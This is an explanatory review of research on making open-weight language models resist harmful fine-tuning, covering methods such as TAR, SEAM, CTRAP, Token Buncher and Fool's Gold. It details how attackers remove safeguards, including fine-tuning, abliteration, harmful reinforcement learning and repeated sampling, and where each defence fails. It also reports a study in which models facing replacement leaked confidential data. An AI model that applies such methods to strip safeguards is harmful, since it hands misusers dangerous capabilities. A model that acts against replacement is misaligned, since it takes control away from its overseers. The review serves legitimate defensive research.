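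The paper's claims about tamper resistance became more modest between versions. The first version reported attacks of up to 5,000 steps and said that the safeguards held "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The abstract of Tamirisa and colleagues' 2025 conference version says "hundreds of steps". The earlier abstract called tamper resistance "a tractable problem", and the later one says only that progress on it "is possible".

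Outside researchers had prompted part of the change by finding that the results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a software fault that made the test attacks reuse orderings from rehearsal. They also found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a significant amount of the restricted material. After they corrected both problems, the protection was consistent for 500 steps and unpredictable after that. This is still about eight times as long as the attacks in rehearsal, but even an amateur could easily fine-tune a model for more than 500 steps.

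A model's resistance depends on the kind of attack as well as its length. One kind combined training on harmless text with training on dangerous text. It brought the model's score on dangerous biology back to 58.7% when the rehearsals left it out, but the score stayed at 29.7% when they included it. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. That is fair, but developers can patch only weaknesses found before release, and attackers can keep looking afterwards. In the first version's tests, TAR failed against fine-tuning with LoRA.

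Honest users could still train the model on an unrelated subject. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised one TAR model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on dangerous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, this training used a learning rate at most a tenth of the rate used in most of the attacks, so it is a fairly weak test of whether ordinary customers could fine-tune the model.

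### Cheaper rehearsals

TAR simulates a new 64-step attack for every update to the model, so its 750 updates for the knowledge safeguards took about 48,000 attack steps. Later methods are designed to get more benefit from each simulated attack.

*AntiDote*, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a second, smaller neural network. This network uses the model's activations on a harmful prompt to produce LoRA weights designed to make the model comply. The two train in turns. The small network learns to produce more damaging weights, and the model learns to refuse despite them. *AntiDote* measures the model's ordinary ability separately, with the damaging weights removed, so that the goals of refusing harmful prompts and keeping that ability interfere less with each other.

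They tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on data that was 20% harmful. The largest, a version of Gemma 3, then gave unsafe answers 9.8% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the same model with ordinary safety training. They report a loss of ordinary ability of under 0.5%, far less than TAR's. But the small network only produces LoRA weights, so the training never includes attacks that change all of the model's weights.

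*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) deals with that kind of attacker and introduces a method called PATCHER. It runs one long attack and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then reuses δ for many updates, each of which lowers

½ · L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ · L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The model thus learns to answer safely both as it is and with the attacker's change added. In the main experiment, PATCHER ran 15 attacks of 300 steps and used each for 1,000 updates. That is 4,500 steps of simulated attack for 15,000 updates.

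Reusing a rehearsed attack makes it less accurate because the model has changed since the rehearsal. The paper proves that, at small learning rates, reuse adds little to the bound on the error in the defender's gradient, and that a difference in the number of steps between the rehearsed and real attacks adds more. The proof assumes that the real attacker uses the same data as the rehearsal.

The experiments suggest that this assumption matters. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful answers and maths problems. When the harmful answers came from the same collection as the rehearsals, the attack success rate on one test was 56.0% with ordinary safety training and 18.2% with PATCHER. When they came from an unfamiliar collection, the rates were 76.1% and 71.4%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in both cases. PATCHER's protection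 also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and rehearsing for more than about 300 steps brought little further benefit.

### What a successful attacker keeps

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences into two groups by their main intended effect. Anchoring defences, which include MLAC, TAR and AntiDote, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let it learn, but try to make its general abilities collapse as it does, which is the aim of Wang and colleagues' self-destructing models. Although Henderson and colleagues coined the name "self-destructing models", their method, MLAC, doesn't train the model to lose its other abilities under attack.

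Anchoring is a form of tamper resistance that TAR, AntiDote and PATCHER don't train for. TAR's retain loss rewards ordinary ability before an attack, but none of the three training objectives penalises ordinary ability after one. An attacker who trains for long enough, or finds a method that the developer didn't train against, may therefore end up with a harmful model that works about as well as the one they downloaded. TAR does lower the model's MMLU score by 12.6 points, but this is an alignment tax, already present in the model that honest users download.

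TAR causes some damage of the kind that load-bearing safety requires, but when the safeguard holds rather than when it is removed. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when an attack failed to recover the dangerous knowledge, the attacked model also did badly on ordinary subjects. The attacker loses little from the failed attempt, since they still have the original download and can start again with different settings.

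Honest users could cause the same damage by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that people who fine-tune a TAR model must keep restricted material out of their data or risk poor performance. For example, a laboratory might damage its copy by training it on the lab's own virology papers.

Task blocking could stop a misuser with a single narrow aim, who might not mind damage to the model's other abilities. For a misuser who wants a generally capable model without refusals, the developer would have to change what the rehearsal rewards. Zloczower and colleagues write the objective of rehearsal methods in a general form:

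L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

L_align keeps the released model safe and useful, θ′ is the model after a simulated attack, and R is a penalty that the developer chooses. In TAR, R is high when the attacked model has lost its safeguard. If R were instead high when the attacked model had kept its general ability, the same procedure would train the model to lose that ability when attacked.

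## Training a model to break down when its safety is removed

One way to make a model lose its general ability under attack is to rehearse the attack and train the attacked copy to produce nonsense. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, do this with a single rehearsed step. In each round, their program takes one step of harmful training to find the weights an attacker would reach. It then measures how likely a model with those weights is to write the word "error" again and again, whatever the user has said. The training minimises

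L_align(θ) + λ · L_collapse(θ − α∇L_harm(θ))

L_align is the loss for ordinary safety training, and the expression in the second pair of brackets is the set of weights after a harmful step of size α. L_collapse is the average of −log p("error") over every position in a set of ordinary conversations, so it is low when the model assigns high probability to "error" at every position. If both terms are low, the model works normally as released, but harmful training moves it towards weights that make it write only the word "error".

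Yi and colleagues chose this drastic response because making models forget harmful knowledge hadn't worked. They attacked Llama 2 models that had been through two kinds of unlearning, which is training meant to erase selected knowledge. The models resisted at first, but within about 400 steps they had learned the harmful examples as well as an undefended model. The researchers attributed this to the models' general ability to learn, which unlearning leaves intact, so CTRAP targets that ability instead.

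With CTRAP, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers 5.2% of the time, averaged over attacks with 100 to 500 harmful examples, compared with 39.4% for the undefended model. In the largest of these attacks, the rates were 11.3% and 65.5%. Customers could still fine-tune protected models to classify film reviews and news stories or to solve maths problems, and average accuracy was within 1 point of that of undefended models.

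Yi and colleagues had in mind a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. An attacker in that setting controls the data but not the training method, which makes this an easier test than open weights would be. The trap is also sensitive to the size of the rehearsed step. In one test, harmfulness was 2.2% at the usual size but above 10% when the step was ten times smaller or larger. The main results include harmfulness after the attack but no score for general ability, so the evidence that models collapse comes from loss curves and a sample answer that is almost entirely the word "error".

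### The three losses of SEAM

Wang and colleagues built their self-destructing models to defend against attackers who have the weights and can train them however they like. Their method, SEAM, arranges the gradients so that training the model to give harmful answers also makes it worse at everything else. SEAM doesn't specify what the model should write once it is broken.

Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. The cosine of the angle between them is

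cos(g_h, g_b) = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed. SEAM minimises a sum of three losses:

L_ul(θ) + α · L_up(θ) + β · L_sd(θ)

- The self-destructive loss, L_sd, is the cosine itself. Lowering it turns the two gradients against each other.
- The unlearning loss, L_ul, is the loss on harmful answers with a minus sign in front, so training makes the model worse at producing them. Wang and colleagues take a logarithm to stop this term from ruining the model.
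- The utility preservation loss, L_up, is the loss on refusals of the same harmful requests, which GPT-4o wrote.

L_up contains no ordinary questions, but Wang and colleagues found that it preserved the model's usefulness better than training on ordinary answers did. They think L_up steadies the model's internal representation of harmful requests, which the unlearning loss disturbs. Without L_up, the model did little better than guessing even before anyone attacked it.

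The unlearning loss amplifies the damage by making the attack longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step of harmful training lowers the model's ability by 0.1 points. The model loses 2 points if the attacker needs 20 steps to get harmful answers, but 20 points if unlearning has raised the harmful loss so far that the attacker needs 200 steps. Wang and colleagues found that attacks did less damage when they left out the unlearning loss, and hardly any when they left out the cosine term.

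### A model with two weights

Imagine a model with only two weights, where the benign gradient g_b is (1, 0) and the harmful gradient g_h is (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so the cosine is (1 × −0.8) + (0 × 0.6) = −0.8. An attacker takes a step of length 0.1 straight down the harmful loss:

change in weights = −0.1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.08, −0.06)

For a small step, a loss changes by roughly its gradient times the change in the weights, multiplied entry by entry and added up:

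change in harmful loss ≈ (−0.8 × 0.08) + (0.6 × −0.06) = −0.10

change in benign loss ≈ (1 × 0.08) + (0 × −0.06) = +0.08

The model gets better at harmful answers and, nearly as fast, worse at ordinary ones.

But the attacker doesn't have to go straight down the harmful loss. The two gradients add up to (0.2, 0.6). A step of length 0.1 in the opposite direction changes the weights by about (−0.032, −0.095), and both losses then fall by about 0.03. A direction like this exists whenever the gradients aren't exactly opposed. For gradients of length 1 with cosine c, both losses fall along it at

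√((1 + c) / 2)

times the speed at which the harmful loss falls on the direct route. That is 0.32 for a cosine of −0.8, 0.07 for −0.99, and zero only for −1. Turning the gradients against each other therefore slows down an attacker who wants to keep the model's abilities, but doesn't block them unless the opposition is perfect. When Wang and colleagues projected the gradients of a protected model onto a plane, the angles between harmful and benign ones were more than 90 degrees, which means opposed but not necessarily opposite.

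The coupling is also local, because SEAM sets the angle between the two gradients at the weights the developer releases, and both gradients change as soon as an attacker moves away from those weights. The damage might stop after a few steps, which would help the attacker, or a direction that lowered both losses might soon stop lowering both, which would help the developer. We can't tell from the two-weight model which happens in a model with billions of weights.

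### Avoiding second derivatives

Lowering the cosine requires calculating how each gradient would change if the weights changed. This information is in the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the table would have 49 billion billion entries, too many to compute or store.

SEAM gets around this because it never needs the whole table, only the table's effect in one direction v. It can estimate that from two ordinary gradients a short distance ε apart:

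H · v ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ)) / ε

The same trick works with a single weight x and a loss of x³, whose gradient is 3x². At x = 1 the gradient is 3, and at x = 1.001 it is 3.006003. The difference divided by 0.001 is 6.003, close to the true second derivative of 6.

For the harmful gradient, v is the part of the benign direction at right angles to the harmful one. For the benign gradient, v is the part of the harmful direction at right angles to the benign one. Each update therefore needs four gradients for the cosine and no Hessian. Wang and colleagues prove that the approximation error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, but rounding errors dominate if ε is too small. A value of 0.001 worked well, while 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more weakened the trap or damaged the model. Including the cosine made training take about three times as long.

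### What SEAM withstood

Most of the tests used Llama 2 7B, which Wang and colleagues protected using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples. They measured ability as the average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness, science and common sense, where guessing would score about 25%. Before any attack, the protected model scored 50.8% and the undefended one 51.6%. Both learned four harmless tasks about equally well, so SEAM did not simply make the model fragile to all further training.

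Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates. The protected model's harmfulness, the average score from an automatic classifier, stayed below 6% throughout. Its ability fell from 47.9% in the weakest attack to about 26% in the two strongest. A more demanding test used seven categories of harm to build the protection and seven others to attack it:

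| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| 1 (weakest) | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

In the strongest attack, the undefended model became harmful and kept nearly all its ability, while the protected one dropped to the level of guessing. The protected model's harmfulness score of zero isn't evidence of good behavior, because the sample answers from a collapsed model are strings of stray words such as "to", "the" and "you", which no classifier would call harmful. In the second attack, the model protected by SEAM stayed both safe and capable, which is ordinary tamper resistance rather than collapse.

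Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its ability is above 30%. By this rule, none of the attacks in the main series compromised Llama 2, but the weakest attack in the table did compromise the protected model, with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% ability. One attack also compromised a protected 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (17.5% and 40.4%), and another compromised an 8-billion-parameter version (12.6% and 35.5%). The protected models were still far less harmful than undefended ones, which scored between 77% and 78% for harmfulness in the same two Llama 3 attacks. Protecting the 8-billion-parameter model also lowered its ability by 6.3 points before any attack, a much higher alignment tax than for Llama 2.

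Honest users might trigger the breakdown by accident if their training data resembles harmful data. To check, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the protected Llama 2 on 2,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model's ability score rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%. In a separate test, it wrongly refused 8% of safe requests, down from 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones. This is encouraging for people such as malware analysts, although they may need to train on data much closer to harmful material.

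The researchers also tried to repair a collapsed model that scored 24.5%. They fine-tuned it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, which were either ordinary, harmful or an equal mixture. This took about 50 times as much computing as the attack and raised the score to 25.8% at best. They suggest that a full repair might take as much computing as training a model from scratch, but they tested only one training recipe on one broken model, which isn't enough to establish that. As with TAR, the attacker can also start again from the original download.

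### Attackers who know about the trap

Several of Wang and colleagues' tests give the attacker some knowledge of SEAM. In one, the attacker trains on harmful answers while also trying to keep the loss on ordinary tasks low, much like the way out in the two-weight example. As the researchers gave ordinary tasks more weight, the protected model's harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and its ability rose from 42.7% to 44.6%. Both increases are expected from the geometry, but they were small. Under the same attack, the undefended model reached 65.7% harmfulness and 52.9% ability. A direction that lowers both losses at the start of training may stop doing so before the attacker has gained much.

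Mixing harmful examples into ordinary data had a similar result. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the protected model reached 9.5% harmfulness with its ability intact at 50.8%. A slow, long attack brought harmfulness to 9.9% and ability to 39.2%, and the model collapsed when the attack ran even longer. Harmfulness stayed below 9% when the attack reversed the cosine loss or left the model's middle layers untouched. These are good results for the defence, though several are close enough to 10% that the model would have counted as compromised under a slightly stricter rule.

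Abliteration made the model protected by SEAM fulfil 98% of harmful requests, compared with 99% for the undefended model. SEAM's trap depends on an attacker following the gradient of the harmful loss, and abliteration doesn't follow any gradient, so it doesn't set off the trap. Wang and colleagues don't report how capable the edited model was, but abliteration usually does little damage to ordinary models. They reduced the success rate to 36% by training the model on longer and more varied refusals. This training makes the refusal direction harder to find, but it doesn't make the model's abilities depend on that direction.

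Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM needs a suitable set of ordinary examples, that computing costs kept them from testing very large models, and that future attacks might pursue one harmful task while preserving other abilities. A misuser with a narrow aim would take this last approach.

### Good answers to the wrong questions

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to get a similar collapse from ordinary fine-tuning, without rehearsed attacks or opposing gradients. Safety training usually aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, but Chen and colleagues require only that it not produce harmful answers. Even a model that can no longer follow any instructions meets this standard.

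The self-degraded defence method trains a model on about 8,000 harmful requests, each paired with a well-written answer to some other question. For example, a request for help with cyberbullying a child gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A program compares the meaning of each request with that of its answer, and replaces any answer close enough to be useful by accident.

The reasoning is that harmful fine-tuning makes harmful answers more likely and the model's original answers less likely. In an ordinary model the original answers are refusals, so the attack destroys the refusals. With this defence the model's original answers are good, informative prose, so the attack should destroy its ability to write such prose. The last step is doubtful, because making a biography of Rowling less likely as a reply to a request about bullying doesn't have to make it less likely as a reply to a question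 about Rowling.

Chen and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about a much simplified model, which selects features of its input and adds up their contributions to the answer. Some features predict the right answer reliably and others only by coincidence. The theorem assumes that the attacked model is a blend of the original and a nearly perfect harmful model. If the original has more reliable features for general tasks than the harmful model, and fewer coincidental ones, then for some settings the attacked model is worse at general tasks than the original. The theorem shows that such a collapse is possible, but not how large the loss will be, whether every attack leads to it, or whether training on mismatched answers produces the required settings.

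A protected Llama 2 chat model scored 47.0% on MMLU. Harmless fine-tuning raised this to 49.1%, and harmful fine-tuning lowered it to 29.3%, not far above guessing. After attacks with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, a judge gave the worst grade for harmfulness to none of the protected model's answers and to 50% to 80% of the ordinary model's. However, the main comparison of abilities doesn't include an ordinary model that underwent the same attack. Harmful fine-tuning can damage a model by itself, so it is unclear how much of the 18-point drop the defence caused.

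Even before an attack, the method also makes the model respond to harmful requests with an irrelevant answer instead of a refusal. Chen and colleagues tried adding a fixed refusal before the irrelevant answer. This version protected the model about as well, though they admit that its responses don't read like natural human replies.

### Attacks that use reinforcement learning

An attacker can also train a model without supplying any harmful answers. In harmful reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each request, a second model scores how harmful they are, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Token Buncher* that this does very little damage to the model's abilities. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 89.4% on school maths problems before the attack and 89.2% after it. Supervised training on harmful answers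 lowered the score to between 33.2% and 87.6%, depending on the learning rate. Reinforcement learning also made the model more harmful than supervised training did. In the paper's tests, defences designed for supervised attacks, including SEAM, mostly failed to stop harmful reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning depends on differences between the scores of a model's answers. Suppose the model writes four answers that score 0, 0, 0 and 1 for harmfulness. The average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards the last answer, which scores 0.75 above it. If the model writes the same refusal four times, all four scores equal the average and training doesn't favour any of them. Token Buncher therefore trains the model to vary its replies to harmful requests as little as possible, which means lowering their entropy H. Feng and colleagues prove that the attacker's gradient can't be longer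 than C · √H, where C is a constant, so cutting the entropy to a hundredth reduces this limit to a tenth.

Low-entropy training alone provides only tamper resistance, and an attacker who knows about it can get around it by rewarding the model for variety. When Feng and colleagues did this to a model with only that training, its rate of harmful answers rose to 71.9% on one test, and it still scored 87.8% in maths.

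The second part of the method, the Token Noiser, is meant to tie the defence to the model's abilities. At each position in a reply to a harmful request, it trains the model to give a probability of 0.99 to the next token of the safe answer and to scatter the remaining 0.01 at random over all the other tokens. The model almost always picks the safe token, so users don't notice the noise. But an attacker who lowers the safe token's probability raises the probability of thousands of random tokens along with the harmful ones, and the model produces gibberish.

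With both parts in place, harmful answers stayed below 2% across three models and four kinds of reinforcement learning. The Qwen model's ability fell under attack as intended:

| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful answers | School maths | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before attack | 5.8% | 89.4% | 57.2% |
| Protected, before attack | 0.0% | 87.6% | 56.1% |
| Protected, after attack | 0.3% | 68.8% | 45.1% |
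| Protected, after an attack that rewards variety | 1.6% | 58.4% | 44.8% |

The models lost only part of their ability, since they still scored above the roughly 10% that guessing earns on MMLU-Pro. As with TAR, they lost it while the safeguard was still working, since they still gave almost no harmful answers.

Token Buncher was weaker against harmful requests that differed a lot from its training requests, such as those framed as role-play or invented scenarios. These raised the share of harmful answers to about 14%, and adding some of them to the defender's training data brought it back below 1%. Feng and colleagues also tried supervised harmful training followed by reinforcement learning. This could make the model more harmful, but it also made the model worse at maths, especially when they added SEAM's cosine loss. They warn that an attacker who accepts a less capable model can still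 get answers with a harmful tone.

### Lying to the attacker

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals, and makes the model's answers unreliable when that happens. The protected model refuses dangerous requests as usual. After abliteration, it answers them fluently, but many of the answers contain an error that makes the procedure fail, such as a wrong quantity or a missing step. Nothing in the answers shows which ones contain errors, so the attacker can't rely on any of them.

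The training simulates abliteration inside the model and teaches the model to give false answers only in that state. Two further losses keep the unaltered model's refusals and its answers to harmless questions close to the originals. In a second stage, the program attacks the current model and samples its answers. Another model classifies each answer as fatally flawed or usable, and preference optimisation makes the flawed ones more likely.

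A simpler experiment shows that training can tie a behaviour to abliteration, the kind of attack that SEAM missed. Russinovich taught a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a harmless marker phrase. When trained under simulated abliteration, the model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before a real attack and 99.98% after it. When trained in its ordinary state, it wrote the phrase in 78.31% of its answers before the attack and 0.14% after.

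Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, applied the method to eight models from five families, and seven met the standards set in advance. After abliteration, 51% to 90% of their answers to unfamiliar dangerous requests in chemistry and biology had a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defence. An automatic grader that rates quality without checking facts still gave most of the attacked models' answers about the same scores.

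An attacker can ask the same question many times and take the most common value for each detail. With 64 answers per question, this recovered a complete, correct procedure for 8.3% of questions with Qwen3-14B and 62.5% with Qwen3.5-27B, though each figure comes from only 24 questions. The difference seems to depend on whether the model varies its false values, which leaves the true one as the most common, or keeps repeating the same false one.

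How well an attacker can repair the model depends on where they get their information. Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3-14B on harmless material cut the share of fatally flawed answers from 83.4% to 42.4%, but the answers became vaguer, and the share of critical details they got right stayed at 16%. Training on unchecked answers from a different model with no safeguards raised that share to 38%, below the undefended model's 53%. When the borrowed answers were deliberately false, training on them did not repair the model.

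The defence works only for a new model, because an attacker who can download an unprotected copy has no use for the protected one. It may also give false answers, stated confidently, to someone who uses an altered model for innocent reasons, and a wrong procedure can be more hazardous than the right one. A check for this found that 6.9% of the protected models' answers may have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the undefended models' wrong answers.

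Fool's Gold doesn't make safety load-bearing in the sense that removing it damages the model's general abilities. The attacked models comply with dangerous requests and remain useful for other things. On questions about harmless laboratory procedures, the defence lowered their accuracy by only about 3 points on average. Fool's Gold comes closer to the stronger version of the claim, which requires a loss in each dangerous ability on a list, because the attacked models become much less reliable sources of dangerous procedures. But this loss is limited to requests whose answers contain steps and quantities to falsify. In categories such as persuasion, where answers contain no such details, the defence didn't change the share of fatally flawed answers.

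## Teaching values and abilities together from the start

With self-destructing models and similar methods, developers connect safety to ability after the model is finished. A more ambitious proposal is to form the connection while the model is still learning, so that a capable model without the values never exists.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that teaching models abilities first and values later is a historical accident. Early models were so weak that researchers concentrated on making them more capable. By the time many people worried about values, a working training procedure already existed, and developers added values as another stage. But a model picks up most of its patterns of reasoning in pre-training, so values taught later remain superficial. Aydin and colleagues want models that "couldn't even function without adhering to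 their baked-in values", which is very close to load-bearing safety.

### Raising a model

The proposal is to rewrite all pre-training text as the experience of one narrator, because ordinary pre-training text comes from a huge number of authors and has no single point of view. For example, the text of *Moby Dick* would follow a passage in which the narrator mentions reading it today. The model would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the forest. The material would progress from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption, and then to hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

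Aydin and colleagues expect the narrator to connect the skills, facts and values the model learns. The model would learn them all through the same "I", which might make it harder to use the skills against the values.

Existing models would do the rewriting. Their safety training is shallow, but it would be adequate for this task because nobody would be attacking them while they wrote, and a new model could learn the same values more deeply from the rewritten text. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to commit to a set of values at the start, that customers may prefer a neutral base model, and that the method may well not be enough alone.

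They ran no experiments, and the central step is doubtful. A model that learns two things from the same passage may not need one to use the other. Someone who learned both French and religion from the same teacher can lose their faith and still speak French. Similarly, an attacker could fine-tune a "raised" model on harmful text, and the proposal doesn't explain why the model would then lose its knowledge of forestry.

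A more elaborate idea, also untested, is to retrain the model on its values each time it gains new abilities, roughly as the brain seems to strengthen memories by replaying them. The prediction is that the values would become so connected to each new ability that bypassing them would degrade general performance. But developers normally use this kind of replay to stop new learning from overwriting old learning, and it can do that even if the model keeps the two quite separate.

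### Depth, redundancy and dependence

Experiments on teaching values earlier or more thoroughly could show that a model's safety is deep, redundant or load-bearing. Safety is deep if it survives later training. It is redundant if the model still refuses after somebody disables one of the mechanisms behind refusal. Safety can have both of these properties without being load-bearing, which requires that the model's abilities get worse when the safety is removed.

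If a model still refuses 95% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 10,000 maths problems, its safety is fairly deep. If it also refuses 95% after an attacker suppresses its main refusal direction, its safety is redundant too. But to measure how much the model's abilities depend on its safeguards, the experimenter has to keep weakening the safeguards until the model complies, and then test its abilities.

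Deep or redundant safeguards can also look as if the model's abilities depend on them, because they take longer to remove and a crude attack damages the model more the longer it continues.

### Rewriting the web

SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, is the nearest thing to a test of model raising. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. Another model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. For example, the caption of a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives a reason. The researchers then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

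After pre-training, every version of the model went through the same instruction training, which included ordinary safety training, and nearly all harmful requests then failed. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school maths problems:

| Pre-training text | Harmful requests fulfilled after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
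| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The model that had seen only the safest text did slightly worse than the ordinary one, perhaps because it hadn't learned to recognise what it should refuse. In Maini and colleagues' own figures, the refusals lowered the rate most, by 8.5 points compared with 5.1 for moral education, although they credit moral education with the largest gain. They added each kind of text on top of the previous ones, so the table doesn't show how well any of them would work alone.

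They got their best result, 8.4%, by also inserting a warning marker at random places in harmful pre-training text. As the finished model writes, a search procedure discards the half of the possible continuations that the model predicts are most likely to lead to the marker. Teaching the marker only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, which is good evidence that timing matters. But people who download the weights don't have to use the search procedure, so 20.0% is probably the better guide for an open-weight model.

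These results show some depth, but the test was mild, because school maths problems aren't an attack. With its safeguards in place, SafeLM did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained on ordinary web text. That comparison measures the alignment tax. Maini and colleagues didn't remove the safeguards and measure what ability was left.

Most of the same team then studied when the teaching should begin. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the model saw only safe text.

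The earliest start was not always best, which counts against Aydin and colleagues' proposal that values should be there from the first token. When the models generated text in the ordinary way, those that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both straight after pre-training and after instruction training. Starting at the beginning or at 20% worked well after maths fine-tuning, and starting at the beginning was best with the search procedure.

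Starting early didn't reduce ability. The model that started at the beginning averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, while the others averaged between 35.6% and 36.7%. But all of these models were weak. They solved only 4.9% to 7.4% of the school maths problems, so they had almost no mathematical ability to lose. Testing whether abilities depend on safeguards would need a much stronger model.

Sam and colleagues also found that an early start made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart using the model's activations. This is useful for steering a model, but a developer trying to mix values into everything the model knows would not want it, because a pattern that stands apart from the rest may be easier to find and remove cleanly. They measured harmful content and not refusals, though, so the finding doesn't settle how easy the refusals would be to remove.

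### Explaining the rules before teaching them

Rewriting hundreds of billions of tokens is expensive, so developers can instead add a short stage, called midtraining, between pre-training and fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues from Anthropic and its fellowship programme used this stage to teach models about a Model Spec, a document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. They trained models on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it, then applied ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour.

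In a small experiment, the documents changed what models learned from the same fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama models on identical statements of preference about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One model had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first then preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second became more pro-American in its political opinions.

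In a more serious test, models managed a company's email and discovered that they might be replaced. They could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. With both the documents and the examples, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and from 54% to 7% in another. With examples that included written reasoning, but without the documents, the rates were 48% and 14%.

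The advantage shrank as the researchers added more examples. In the second Qwen model, late training alone brought the rate close to zero, without any documents, once it included enough examples with written reasoning. The extra stage therefore made learning more efficient for this model but wasn't necessary to achieve that rate. Li and colleagues were studying how far good behaviour spreads to new situations, and their published summary reports no attempt to train the behaviour away or to measure what the models could do without it.

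Whether such teaching survives later training for ability depends on how deeply the model learns it, and the evidence from OpenAI is discouraging. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes three versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on about 230,000 documents, mostly fiction and invented articles, about AI systems that behave well, another on as many about AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through the same training in maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

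On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. On more realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour usually did about as well as the one trained on documents about good behaviour. The average scores of all three models were statistically indistinguishable on tests where they acted as agents.

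The three models also had similar scores in science and competitive programming, including the one trained on stories of treacherous machines. This isn't good evidence against dependence, because the models behaved almost alike by the end, so the experiment can't show what happens to ability when values differ. It does show that the effect of many documents (about 340 million tokens) can fade under ordinary training for ability. Much of the difference from Li and colleagues' results may be because OpenAI used stories instead of explanations and didn't follow them with examples of good behaviour.

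Other work at OpenAI casts doubt on the diagnosis. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial behaviour. They report that the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. If these results hold up, values taught late needn't be shallow, and the problem with ordinary safety training may be its content as much as its timing. But persistence is a matter of depth, and doesn't show that the models' abilities depend on their good behaviour.

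### More than one way to refuse

Coalson and Hong train a model to have several independent ways to refuse. This training comes after the model's abilities have formed, but it is also meant to make safety part of the model's structure. It reduced the success rate of six kinds of jailbreak to an average of 1.6% across five models. The undefended models averaged between 11% and 48%.

One of their additional experiments comes closer to measuring dependence than anything else in this line of work. They looked for safety neurons, small units in the network that matter for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. They switched off increasing numbers of these neurons and measured compliance, as well as average accuracy on six tests of reading, reasoning and science.

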